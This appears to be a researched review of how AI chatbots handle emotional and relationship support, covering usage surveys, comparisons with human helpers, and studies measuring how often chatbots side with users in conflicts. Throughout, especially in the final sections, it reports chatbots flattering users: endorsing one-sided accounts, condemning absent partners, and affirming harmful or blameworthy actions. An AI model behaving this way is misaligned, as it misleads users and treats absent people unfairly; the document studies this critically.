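# Emotional support from AI chatbots: how well they handle people's relationships, and how their failures could be corrected

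## What do people seek from chatbots when they are upset, and what counts as adequate support?

Emotional support from AI chatbots is the comfort, advice or company that people get from conversations with programs such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Their makers designed these chatbots for general use, not as therapists or companions, but people also bring them quarrels, break-ups and lonely evenings. Whether the help is any good depends partly on someone outside the conversation, such as a partner, mother or colleague, whom the user describes but who doesn't give their own account.

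### How common is it?

In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Of the 49% who use chatbots, one in five said they have used one "for emotional support or advice", which comes to 10% of all adults. The share falls sharply with age: *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Pew Research Center, 2026) puts it at 20% of all adults aged 18 to 29, 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and older. The figure for the youngest group includes the third of them who don't use chatbots. Among those who do, the share is about 30%, compared with 20% of chatbot users of all ages.

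Estimates for teenagers vary more widely. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, also for Pew, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 and found that 12% had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice. A few weeks later, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 and found 19.2%. Age explains some of the gap, since the older people in the second sample were much more likely to say yes. Wording probably explains some of it too. According to RAND's summary of its survey, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the subject was "advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed". People who would never say they seek emotional support might well say yes to that. A similar RAND survey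 a year earlier had found 13.1%.

The highest figures need the most care because they depend on who was surveyed and what counted as use. *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* reports that 24% of the US adults it surveyed use such models for their mental health, but its sample probably included too many technology enthusiasts. A conservative correction lowers the estimate to between 13 and 17 million people, or roughly 5 to 6% of adults. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users", a group that includes anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months. Two thirds of the group had used it to amuse themselves, while 38% had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships. That 38% is about 10% of internet-using adults, in line with Pew's figure. In Britain,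 Enock and Margetts's *Large Language Models in the UK* puts use for personal and emotional support at 31%, but only among regular users.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, counted conversations. Researchers sampled a million from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from distinct users, and used a model to identify those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 6% qualified, and 12% of these concerned relationships, so relationship guidance made up less than 1% of the 639,000. This is consistent with the surveys, which count people. Someone who asks Claude about his girlfriend once and about spreadsheets 99 times is a "yes" in Pew's survey, but only 1% of his conversations are about her. The study looked for requests for guidance ("Should I…?"), so it may have missed people who only wanted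 to vent.

One adult in ten, and one in five of the young, is therefore a fair working estimate for the United States.

People who are upset want different things from chatbots. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes venting, in which a person wants to release a feeling and have someone acknowledge it, from advice-seeking, in which the person wants to work out what to do. Among 14,040 Reddit users who had posted in both kinds of forum, the venting posts contained more all-or-nothing language and the advice-seeking posts more tentative language. A chatbot is therefore likely to get a more one-sided account from users who only want to be heard than from those who want advice. In the Elon University poll, 53% of companion users turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues,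 2026) cites earlier research in which users valued a listener that is always available and does not judge. Some users also have nobody else to ask.

### One quarrel, four replies

Suppose a woman and her boyfriend had planned an evening together, but he came home two hours late without calling. She shouted at him, and he said he could not talk to her while she was like this and went to sleep on the sofa. Now she writes to a chatbot that he obviously does not care about her and that she is going to her sister's in the morning without telling him. Here are four replies the chatbot could give.

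- Validating: "That sounds like a miserable evening. You had been looking forward to it, and two hours of waiting would leave most people hurt and angry."
- Endorsing: "He has shown you where you come on his list. Someone who cared would have called. Go to your sister's; you don't owe him an explanation."
- Reframing: "There may be another way to read the sofa. Some people leave an argument because they are afraid of what they will say next."
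- Asking: "Did he say why he was late, before it turned into a row?"

Emotional validation means telling someone that their feelings are understandable, without judging whether their view of events is right. A chatbot can acknowledge that the user is hurt without hearing her boyfriend's side. Endorsement means agreeing with the user's account of what happened, who is to blame or what to do. The endorsing reply above does all three, based only on an angry user's account. Chi and colleagues divide endorsement further, scoring agreement with the user's moral view of other people separately from agreement with the user's explanation of events.

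Reframing offers another way to see the situation; psychologists call this mental step cognitive reappraisal. One risk is that it can involve guessing at someone's motives. The reply about the sofa guesses at the boyfriend's motives just as the endorsing reply does, though its guess is kinder and qualified with "may". Reframing can still be useful. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people’s relationships* (2026) describes a man in Washington, Keven Cotton, who used ChatGPT after a disagreement with his wife and saw how each of them might have misunderstood the other. He credited therapy with teaching him to use it that way.

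The question about lateness is mild and mainly serves to get information the chatbot lacks. A harder question would be, "If you leave without telling him, what do you hope he will understand from it?" This is a calibrated challenge, meaning disagreement or a hard question offered when the case calls for it, in a form the person can take in. Timing is part of the calibration. If the chatbot opened with the same question, before acknowledging her distress, it would probably read as a rebuke.

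Endorsing the user's view can be appropriate. If the boyfriend had thrown a plate at her, "that was wrong, and you are right to go" would be a better answer than careful neutrality. The fault is agreeing with or praising the user more than the case warrants, which researchers call sycophancy. When a user gets a date or a sum wrong, one can look up the truth and see whether the chatbot gave way, but nobody can look up whether the boyfriend cares. Sycophancy about the user's actions, perspective or self-image, where no such check exists, is called social sycophancy. Anthropic gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side, and found sycophancy more often in relationship conversations than in guidance as a whole. Such a verdict on an absent person is a relational failure, meaning a reply or pattern of replies that supports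 the user badly as a person among other people.

Support can also go wrong through repetition. Psychologists who study friendship use the term co-rumination for two people repeatedly dwelling on a problem together. Friends might go over a quarrel with a boyfriend several times in a week, and though each conversation is warm, the boyfriend looks a little worse after each one. Chi and colleagues, who trace the idea to work by Rose in 2002, describe how validation and real engagement can go together with a sustained negative focus and growing distress. They offer co-rumination as an analogy for chatbots, which seems the right level of confidence. A chatbot has no grievances of its own to add, but it can keep discussing the same problem at any hour, for as long as the user wants.

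### Adequate by what standard?

The easiest standard to apply is how the reply feels to the user, and chatbots do well by it. In the RAND survey, 92% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful. In the Elon University poll, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after an exchange, and 16% said they often or sometimes feel worse. These feelings matter because a person who feels brushed off will not take in whatever comes next. But RAND cautions that the 92% may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter, and 35% of the Elon group said their bot at times agrees with them too much. People are also more pessimistic about chatbots in general than about their own. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Among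 those under 30, the group that uses chatbots most for support, 49% thought they do more to hurt lonely people and 23% thought they do more to help.

Another standard is what a skilled observer sees the helper do. Chi and colleagues had clinically trained raters and ordinary people mark chatbot replies for the behaviours defined above. A majority of the lay raters noticed endorsement in only 60% of the replies where both trained raters had found it, although they correctly found none in 86% of the replies without it. It seems that people often mistake an endorsing reply for a kind one, which is a serious problem for any test that relies on what users like. Observer ratings have limits too. They apply ideas of good helping from the clinic, where people come for treatment, and they are usually based only on the text of the reply.

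Support can also be judged by what happens afterwards, such as whether she slept, whether the two of them talked, and whether they are on better terms a month later. The boyfriend's interests count too. Evidence on these outcomes is slow and expensive to collect. Amat-Lefort and colleagues summarise one large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a chatbot's advice after a single twenty-minute session, but their well-being was no better two to three weeks later. In Pew's February survey, 13% of chatbot users said chatbots help their relationships with other people, 15% said they hurt them and 72% said neither. However, Pew asked all users, most of whom never seek support from chatbots.

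When these standards conflict, the outcome should matter most, because the purpose of support is to help the person. The outcome is also the hardest to attribute to any one reply, so much of the argument has to rest on the other two standards.

Whether a chatbot's support is adequate also depends on the alternative. A therapist has training, professional duties and months in which to learn the story. In the RAND survey, 19.8% of young people had received counselling, about as many as had used a chatbot. Those who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician were more likely to use one, so some use chatbots in addition to professional care. Compared with friends, chatbots ask little of the user. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) draws on research on close relationships to argue that chatbots can be responsive in ways people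 experience as supportive, but make only superficial demands in return. The user gets no practice in negotiating with someone or giving something up for them. A friend may also have met the person the user is upset about. But friends do take sides, and chatbots appear to reproduce this tendency. When Chi and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to answer as a close friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than it did by default. Instructing it to answer as a licensed therapist had the opposite effect.

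Some people who confide in a chatbot would otherwise tell no one. In a YouGov poll reported by The Next Web, 13% of US adults said they had told a chatbot a secret or problem that they had told no human. Anthropic found that 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, but transcripts cannot show whom they would have asked without Claude. For a quarrel late on a weekday night, most people's realistic alternative is a friend or nobody, so a chatbot's reply can be better than no reply and still be worse than what a sensible friend would have written.

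### How developers train chatbots, and how models grade them

Which of the four replies a chatbot gives depends heavily on its training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. It gains language and a great deal of knowledge this way, but no consistent way of answering people. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate example replies. In preference training, people or other models rate alternative replies to the same message, and the model is adjusted to favour the kinds that rated better. The result depends on what the raters notice. If they mistake endorsement for warmth, as the lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study often did, they will not mark it down.

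Researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' replies against written criteria, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of conversations. Chi and colleagues used two, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5. For each of nine behaviours, a judge first decided whether the reply showed it at all and then rated its strength from 1 to 4. Both judges agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters. Anthropic also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to sort the conversations behind its usage figures. Staff checked a small subset of the grading by hand, and the company warns that some conversations may be in the wrong category. A judge may also score a reply too generously when it shares habits with the model that wrote it. To reduce this risk, Chi and colleagues used judges that had written none of the replies.

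## How do chatbots' supportive replies compare with those of people?

Readers usually find a chatbot's reply to an upset person more compassionate than a human's, even when the human is a trained crisis volunteer. Therapists who read longer exchanges praise the chatbot's warmth but complain that it gives advice before finding out what is going on.

### Rated compassion

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four preregistered experiments with 556 participants in total. The team wrote ten short first-person accounts, half of them about happy events and half about painful ones. Participants read each account with two replies, one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4. They scored both for compassion on a scale from 1 to 5 and chose the one that answered the account better. (The fourth experiment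 used only six of the accounts.)

The human writers were a reasonably strong comparison group. For the first two experiments, ten people recruited online wrote replies, and the researchers kept the five writers whom a panel ranked as most compassionate. For the other two, the replies came from five volunteers at the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto who had trained to answer crisis calls. The researchers generated five GPT-4 replies to each account and used them all, without selecting the best.

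GPT-4 scored higher than people in every comparison. It averaged 4.08 and 4.06 against the selected amateurs' 3.50 and 3.60. Against the crisis volunteers, it averaged 4.08 to their 3.47, and 3.91 to their 3.41 in the last experiment. Its lead was larger for painful accounts, where support matters most, than for happy ones (0.85 points against 0.32 in the first experiment). In the last experiment, participants also rated how understanding, validating and caring the replies were. GPT-4 scored higher on all three, with its largest lead on caring.

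*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) summarises an earlier study with similar results. Health professionals compared AI answers with doctors' answers from a Reddit forum for medical questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI answer in 78.6% of 585 cases and found the AI answers more empathetic.

There are two reasons to discount these results a little. Crisis volunteers normally talk with callers, so they can hear the person's voice and ask questions, but here each wrote a single message to an invented stranger. The validation scale also counts agreeing with the person alongside accepting the person's feelings, so a reply could gain points for agreement, which lay readers often fail to notice. That might explain part of GPT-4's lead on validation, but it is less likely to explain the compassion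 scores, which came from questions about warmth and how well the reply reflected the person's emotional state.

### Does the "AI" label change the ratings?

People who use ChatGPT know they are not writing to a person, so ratings by readers who don't know who wrote a reply may overstate its value to users. In their second and third experiments, Ovsyannikova and colleagues told about half of the participants which reply came from AI. The label cut GPT-4's lead over the selected amateurs from 0.65 points to 0.27, and its lead over the crisis volunteers from 0.83 to 0.38. Participants who saw the labels still chose GPT-4's reply over the volunteer's 62% of the time, compared with 74% among those who did not.

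The label may matter more to the person who needs the support than to an onlooker. In an earlier experiment that both teams discuss, participants described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply. AI-written replies made them feel more heard than human-written ones, but believing a machine had written the reply made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so participants felt equally heard by AI and by people.

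Wenger and colleagues tested whether people would choose to receive replies from a human or an AI. In their first three experiments, with 152, 196 and 195 participants, people imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit a father who had just died in his sleep. For each situation, they chose to draw a reply from one of two decks, truthfully labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". A fourth experiment used the participants' own troubles. People chose the human deck more often, but they rated the replies they drew from the AI deck as better and as showing more effort.

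However, participants rated only the replies they had chosen to receive. Most of the AI deck's ratings came from people who chose it often, and they may have liked AI to begin with. The two papers are also not fully independent, because Michael Inzlicht co-wrote both and the third experiment by Wenger and colleagues reused material from the earlier paper.

To someone who knows she is writing to a chatbot, a single reply from a model like GPT-4 probably feels about as supportive as a good reply from a human stranger, and perhaps a little more so. That is impressive for a model now more than two years old.

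### The next turn in a conversation

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the healthcare company Hippocratic AI and three American universities, comes closer to real conversation than tests of single messages because it asks for replies partway through a chat. Its 300 items are based on chats between crowdworkers, in which one played a distressed person and the other a supporter with brief training. Each chat stops at a moment that calls for a good response, such as when the person asks whether to leave a relationship. People and models then write the supporter's next message. Twelve people wrote the human replies, with three answering each item, and 16 models answered every item. Every reply had to be one to three sentences long.

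Human raters compared replies in pairs without knowing who had written them. When one reply came from a model and the other from a person, raters preferred the model's reply 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8% of the time, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's reply about 57% of the time.

That average combines strong and weak models, so the researchers ranked them individually with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise judgments into a ranking. It gives each system a strength θ, and the chance that system i beats system j is e^θi / (e^θi + e^θj). OpenAI's GPT-5 came first. Eight of the 16 models ranked above the best human entry, and the other eight, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ranked below it. Hippocratic AI's own model, Polaris 4.0, came second, which is a reason not to rely on the exact order.

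The replies that the original supporters typed during the live chats ranked last, below those of every model and those of the people who later answered the same points in the chats for the benchmark. Those later writers had passed some vetting, so the two groups of people are not strictly comparable, but the result suggests that raters reward careful composition, which models are very good at.

*HEART* also found a weakness in the models' replies, which relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. A language model labelled the replies with 15 counselling strategies, such as reflecting the person's feelings, asking for clarification or offering a different perspective. People used these strategies more evenly than models did. Some of the difference may arise because the human replies came from twelve writers with different habits. Still, a user who takes every quarrel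 to the same chatbot will get the same few strategies each time.

For 20 of the items, the researchers rewrote the distressed person's messages to make them angry, sceptical or resistant to help. The best models outscored the average person on the ordinary items but only matched the average person on these. People more often set a boundary or openly acknowledged tension in the conversation, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked with more cooperative support seekers. Twenty items are too few to be conclusive, but this seems like the right place to look for failures, since people who have just had a row are often angry and not very cooperative.

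### Questions and advice

Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, studied longer exchanges, using two scripted scenarios of five or six messages each. In one, the user is torn between a girlfriend and their family's wishes. In the other, the user describes depression and social anxiety and eventually mentions suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists, with 3 to 49 years of experience, answered the messages as if texting a real person. Seven chatbots answered the same messages in May 2024, including three general-purpose ones (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet) and four companion or character apps.

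Two raters, one trained in psychotherapy, then coded each message using a standard list of therapeutic techniques. The table gives the average number of times each side used a technique across both scenarios.

| | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the user to say more about something specific | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Making a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Psychoeducation (explaining feelings and symptoms) | 2.4 | 3.7 |
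| Affirming something the user did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Expressing sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Naming the user's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Total words written | 393 | 1,415 |

The difference in sympathy could be due to chance, and there was no difference in naming emotions. The other differences are statistically significant. Therapists mostly asked questions, whereas chatbots mostly made suggestions. Length may explain some of this, because the chatbots wrote 3.6 times as much and so had more room for suggestions. But they asked about half as many questions, despite having more room for those too.

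The therapists also read transcripts from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika, without knowing which was which, and commented as they read. They agreed that the chatbots were good at validating feelings and expressing empathy, but were bothered that the chatbots began giving advice with so little information. One therapist pointed out that the user might have met the girlfriend the night before or three years earlier. Another noted that in some traditional families nobody argues with the father, so a suggestion to reason with him would show the user that the chatbot had not understood the situation. The same therapist compared the chatbot to a trainee so keen to help that they tell clients what to do.

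A chatbot can write in a pleasant style and still be unfair to someone who is absent. Pi, a companion chatbot, clearly failed in this way in the family scenario. It called the girlfriend's anger and threats unfortunate and told the user "you deserve to be with someone who respects and supports you". A therapist objected that this was unfair to the girlfriend, since Pi had only the user's account of her, and that it could make the user angrier with her. Pi still received the most points when the therapists ranked the three chatbots on this scenario, though the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. The therapists generally preferred the companions' short, conversational messages to ChatGPT's textbook manner.

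Not all of the chatbots' suggestions may count against them. Someone who asks a chatbot how to word an apology presumably wants some wording, and the therapists' view that clients do better when they reach their own conclusions is about therapy. Advice given before the chatbot knows the basic facts is harder to defend. The chatbots also failed to adjust their firmness to the situation. They were directive about the family problem but became tentative when the user mentioned suicide, which is when the therapists became firm.

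The user's messages were scripted, so the next one was the same whatever the therapist or chatbot had written, and their questions never got an answer. We can therefore use the study to compare how many questions therapists and chatbots asked, but not how much those questions helped.

### Listening over a whole conversation

In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), three researchers at Imperial College London, had a second language model play the person in distress. They first defined seven simulated support seekers, each with a low, medium or high level of ten characteristics, including several personality traits, ways of coping, resilience, and reactance, which is a tendency to resist being told what to do. They conveyed these levels in the prompts through items from psychological questionnaires. To make a seeker cope passively,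 for example, they wrote in its prompt that it was likely to agree with a statement about staying in bed when ill. Two pairs of seekers were identical except for gender or age.

The researchers next checked whether these personalities came through in conversation. Four language models read the transcripts, without access to the profiles, and estimated each seeker's characteristics. When GPT-4.1 played the seekers, the estimates correlated at 0.78 with the intended levels. The correlation fell to 0.41 when the researchers deleted the profile from the prompt and left only the biography and the scenario. So the seekers acted out their profiles to a fair degree, and the researchers used GPT-4.1 to play them from then on.

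In the main test, every seeker had learned that day that a close relative had dementia, and had no family or friends to turn to. Each one talked to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 for up to ten turns a side, producing 28 conversations. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, scored the transcripts on several scales of distress and helping skill without seeing the seekers' profiles. It also counted behaviours that guidance on crisis support discourages.

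The four models' replies were long, averaging from 276 words for DeepSeek to 587 for Mistral, and 89% of all replies exceeded 160 words. The models wrote between 1.8 and 3.3 words for each word from the seeker. Acute stress reduces people's attention and working memory, which is why crisis guidance puts listening and calming before information. Someone under the stress of a new diagnosis may not finish a 300-word message.

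The third shared failure was offering solutions before exploring the problem. The auditor counted 4.3 instances per conversation for Mistral, 1.0 for GPT-4.1, and 0.7 each for Claude and DeepSeek. In the three models other than Mistral, the fault was much milder than the paper's overall summary might suggest.

The auditor found no case in which a model rushed past an emotional disclosure and few in which one overstepped its role, though both failures were expected. On a 0–36 scale of crisis-intervention skill, Claude scored 31.1 and Mistral 19.6, so a model can write long replies and still show considerable skill. The seekers seemed less stressed by the end with all four models, but the drop was statistically reliable only for GPT-4.1. The models did not detectably differ in how the seekers' feelings changed. Differences between seekers explained about half of the variation, more than differences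 between models did.

Of the results from simulated people, the mood scores deserve the least confidence. A language model wrote the seeker's lines, and it may have picked up the other model's calm tone, which would look like relief. The counts of premature advice depend on the judgement of a single auditor model, made by the same company as GPT-4.1, one of the models tested (although GPT-4.1 did not come first overall). The word counts are much more reliable, since anyone can check them, but they may make the models look better than they would with real people. Judging from the figures, the simulated seekers wrote roughly 150 to 190 words per turn, and a real person typing on a phone in distress would probably write less.

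The study has other limits. It covers one kind of crisis, in a British setting, and each seeker spoke to each model only once. A dementia diagnosis is unlike a quarrel because there is no absent person to blame. The study had no human supporters, so "too much talking" means too much by the standards of crisis guidance. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested. Still, Fonseca and colleagues used a very different method from Scholich and colleagues and found the same pattern that the latter had found in chatbots from 2024, so I expect it is more than an accident of either design.

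### How both findings can hold

The age of the models does not explain why some studies' findings are favourable to chatbots and others' are critical, since Ovsyannikova et al. and Scholich et al. both tested versions of GPT-4 from the first half of 2024. Disagreement about compassion does not explain it either, since the therapists also praised the chatbots' compassion in the transcripts.

The comparison depends partly on what the researchers asked the models to do. Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an empathetic response. The *HEART* researchers told the models to act as a supportive listener, acknowledge feelings and write no more than three sentences. Fonseca and colleagues gave their models only a minimal default instruction, and the models wrote hundreds of words. Most users never tell a chatbot to be brief and listen, so their experience is probably closer to what Fonseca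 and colleagues found.

A reader who sees only one reply also has little chance to notice that it came too early. In the case of the woman whose boyfriend came home two hours late, one chatbot might describe her hurt very tactfully and suggest how to open the conversation in the morning. A friend might write, "Oh no. What happened?" Most raters would probably prefer the chatbot's message because it is warmer and contains more. But the friend is about to learn why he was late, which could change the best advice. Most of a question's value comes in the next few turns, which a test of single replies leaves out.

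Research on health chatbots often uses the kind of test that favours them. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 286 studies available by July 2025. In 85 of them, people only rated the chatbot's output or supplied material for comparison, and another 52 involved no people. Together these are nearly half of the total. Only 30 of the studies dealt with mental health, so the proportion may differ for emotional support, but in any field rating a reply takes less work than following a conversation.

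People can judge chatbots differently when they take part in the conversation themselves. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, participants talked for 20 minutes with a person face to face, with a person online, or with the companion chatbot Replika. The chatbot conversations were the most positive in tone, yet participants found the human partners more responsive and liked them more. The result might not apply to today's general-purpose chatbots, because Replika may have been a weaker conversationalist. It does suggest that warmly worded replies don't always make people feel that someone is responding to them.

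### A helper that needs nothing

Smith and colleagues offer another explanation for that result. People find it rewarding when someone selective chooses them, and a human partner might not have been interested. A chatbot responds attentively to anyone who opens the app, so its kind replies may mean less to the user, however well worded they are.

People also benefit from giving support. Smith and colleagues cite research that links it to better relationships and even to lower mortality. If the woman rings her sister instead of writing to a chatbot, the sister gives up part of her evening, but she may ring back next month about trouble at work, and the woman can then help her. The woman can only receive support from a chatbot, because it has no troubles of its own.

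For some people, a chatbot's lack of needs is an advantage. Help from a friend can create an obligation to return it, and someone who has already phoned the same friend three times this week may be relieved to have no such obligation. It is also unclear how much comfort depends on the helper having needs. According to a standard theory of intimacy, people feel close to someone when they disclose something personal and the response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. A chatbot can produce that feeling without having any needs. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues report, participants discussed something stressful with a chatbot. Their stress fell most when the chatbot both validated their emotions and disclosed something about itself, so even simulated give-and-take seems to have some effect.

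The card-deck experiments are relevant to this disagreement but do not resolve it. People credited the AI replies with more effort but still preferred to draw from the human deck, so something other than the quality of the replies or their apparent effort must have attracted them. They may have wanted a person to care, as the argument about reciprocity would predict, but habit or distrust of AI could equally explain the preference.

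The argument seems strongest when applied to a person's social life as a whole. If a chatbot helps someone through one bad evening, it hardly matters that it gave nothing up to do so, but if it gradually replaces a woman's sister, the woman loses someone to look after as well as someone to talk to. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from small samples and from companion apps. They expect better memory to remove some current limits, such as having to explain the same background again, but they see the lack of mutual influence as the greatest difference between chatbots and people.

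## How often do chatbots take the user's side in a conflict?

Pi's judgment of the absent girlfriend was one reply to one scripted message. Several research teams have measured how common such replies are, with results ranging from 9% to almost 90%, depending on which conversations they chose and which replies they counted. Most of the models they tested tend to side with the user, but some do so much more than others, and the best-known figures are easy to misread.

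### The largest comparison with people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how common one-sided replies are in the first part of the study. The paper is best known for its experiments on how such replies affect people. The study tested 11 models between March and August 2025. Four were commercial (OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash), and seven were open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. All 11 are now more than a year old.

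The researchers sent the models three sets of messages. The first was 3,027 requests for personal advice from earlier studies, each with a human answer, usually a popular Reddit reply and occasionally a professional columnist's. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong. The third was 6,560 sentences in which people mentioned doing or planning something that might harm themselves or others, such as pretending to have sent documents earlier.

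The table shows how often replies affirmed what the user had done or planned, leaving out replies that took no clear stance.

| Messages | Models (average) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors were judged in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| Statements of harmful actions | 47% | No comparison |

In one of the Reddit posts, someone had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park after finding no bins. The human reply blamed the poster, saying that visitors should take their rubbish home if a park has no bins. GPT-4o cleared the poster and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

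### What "49% more often" means

The study's main finding is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view. Most readers would take that as a relative increase, from the human rate of 39% on the advice questions to about 58%, but the models' actual rate was 87%.

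The counts behind these percentages appear in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. The measure is the action endorsement rate:

action endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + non-affirming replies)

On the advice questions, GPT-4o explicitly affirmed the user's action in 577 replies and explicitly declined to in 55, a rate of 91% (577/632). The human answers affirmed it in 369 cases and declined to in 574, a rate of 39% (369/943). The 11 models averaged 87%, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than double it. The overall figure of 49% must also be in percentage points, because it is close to the gaps of 48 points on the advice questions and 51 on the Reddit posts, and because nobody can calculate a relative increase from a human rate of zero.

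### The replies that took no side

Only about a fifth of GPT-4o's answers to the advice questions (632) took an explicit stance. The median model gave 885 such answers to roughly 3,000 questions. A language model had labelled each answer as explicitly affirming, explicitly not affirming, implicitly affirming (for instance, by helping with a plan without commenting on it) or neutral. The researchers dropped answers with the last two labels from the main measure because people could not reliably tell the labels apart. Two trained annotators agreed on only 49% of answers when they used all four labels, but on 84% when they used only the first two.

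Leaving those replies out is reasonable, but it changes what the rate means. In the preprint's counts across all replies to the advice questions, models explicitly affirmed the user's action 25% of the time on average, compared with 12% for people. They explicitly disapproved 3% of the time, compared with 19% for people. Models therefore differed from people more in how rarely they disapproved (about a sixth as often) than in how often they affirmed (about twice as often).

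So when the woman whose boyfriend came home late asks for advice, the most likely reply doesn't say who was right. It might help her word the note she leaves in the morning, which supports her plan without defending it. When the researchers recalculated the results with implicit affirmations included, the models still affirmed users more often than people did. When they counted explicit affirmations as a share of all replies, two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, explicitly affirmed users no more often than people did.

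The choice of denominator can also change how models compare. Among the statements of harmful actions, GPT-5 explicitly affirmed 284 and objected to 218, so it affirmed 57% of those it took a stance on. Claude affirmed more, 492, but also objected to 1,213, so its rate was only 29%. GPT-5 scored worse mainly because it took a stance on just 8% of the statements and so objected to few of them. Some of its other replies were implicit affirmations, though, so its low count of explicit ones doesn't show that it rarely endorsed harmful actions.

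### A human rate of zero

The 51% result for the Reddit posts could reflect poor judgement rather than partiality. The human rate is 0% because the researchers chose posts that people had already condemned. They told the models to output only a verdict for this set, so a model choosing at random would have cleared about half the posters. When the models could write freely, the average rose to 56%. To tell partiality from poor judgement, we would also need to know how often the models blame people whom the forum cleared.

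*ELEPHANT* (2025), an early version of a paper from largely the same team, reports both kinds of error for eight models. On average, the models cleared 44% of the posters Reddit had blamed and blamed 25% of those Reddit had cleared. They leaned towards the user, but much less than a comparison of 51% with 0% suggests.

The models also varied widely around the average. GPT-4o cleared 52% of the posters who had been judged at fault and blamed only 5% of those who had been cleared, so its errors were almost all in the user's favour. Gemini 1.5 Flash erred the other way, clearing 18% of the first group and blaming 47% of the second. Mistral-7B made both errors at similar rates (37% and 44%), which looks more like weak judgement than flattery.

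The models were also more likely to excuse a poster whom Reddit users had blamed if the poster mentioned a husband or boyfriend rather than a wife or girlfriend. Reddit users' verdicts differed in the same direction, but by a smaller amount.

### Telling the story from both sides

The final version of *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that largely avoids the objection that Reddit users are too harsh and the models have better judgement. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers Reddit users had cleared and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. They then gave a model both versions in separate conversations and asked for a one-word verdict on each. A model with consistent standards should blame whichever person it thinks is at fault and clear the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model clears both.

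For example, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother asks whether it was wrong to go out for a much-needed evening with colleagues. If a model reassures both of them, it has sided with the user each time.

The 11 models cleared both people in 48% of pairs on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest score, 15%, followed by GPT-5 at 22% and GPT-4o at 40%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 65%, and Llama-3-8B had the highest score, 68%. Random verdicts would clear both people in 25% of pairs, so the average is well above chance, though three of the commercial models scored below chance.

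A low score does not prove that a model is fair, because a model that blamed everybody would score zero. Gemini's tendency to blame people whom Reddit had cleared probably lowered its score. The one-word format also prevents a model from saying that both people behaved reasonably, which is sometimes true in a misunderstanding.

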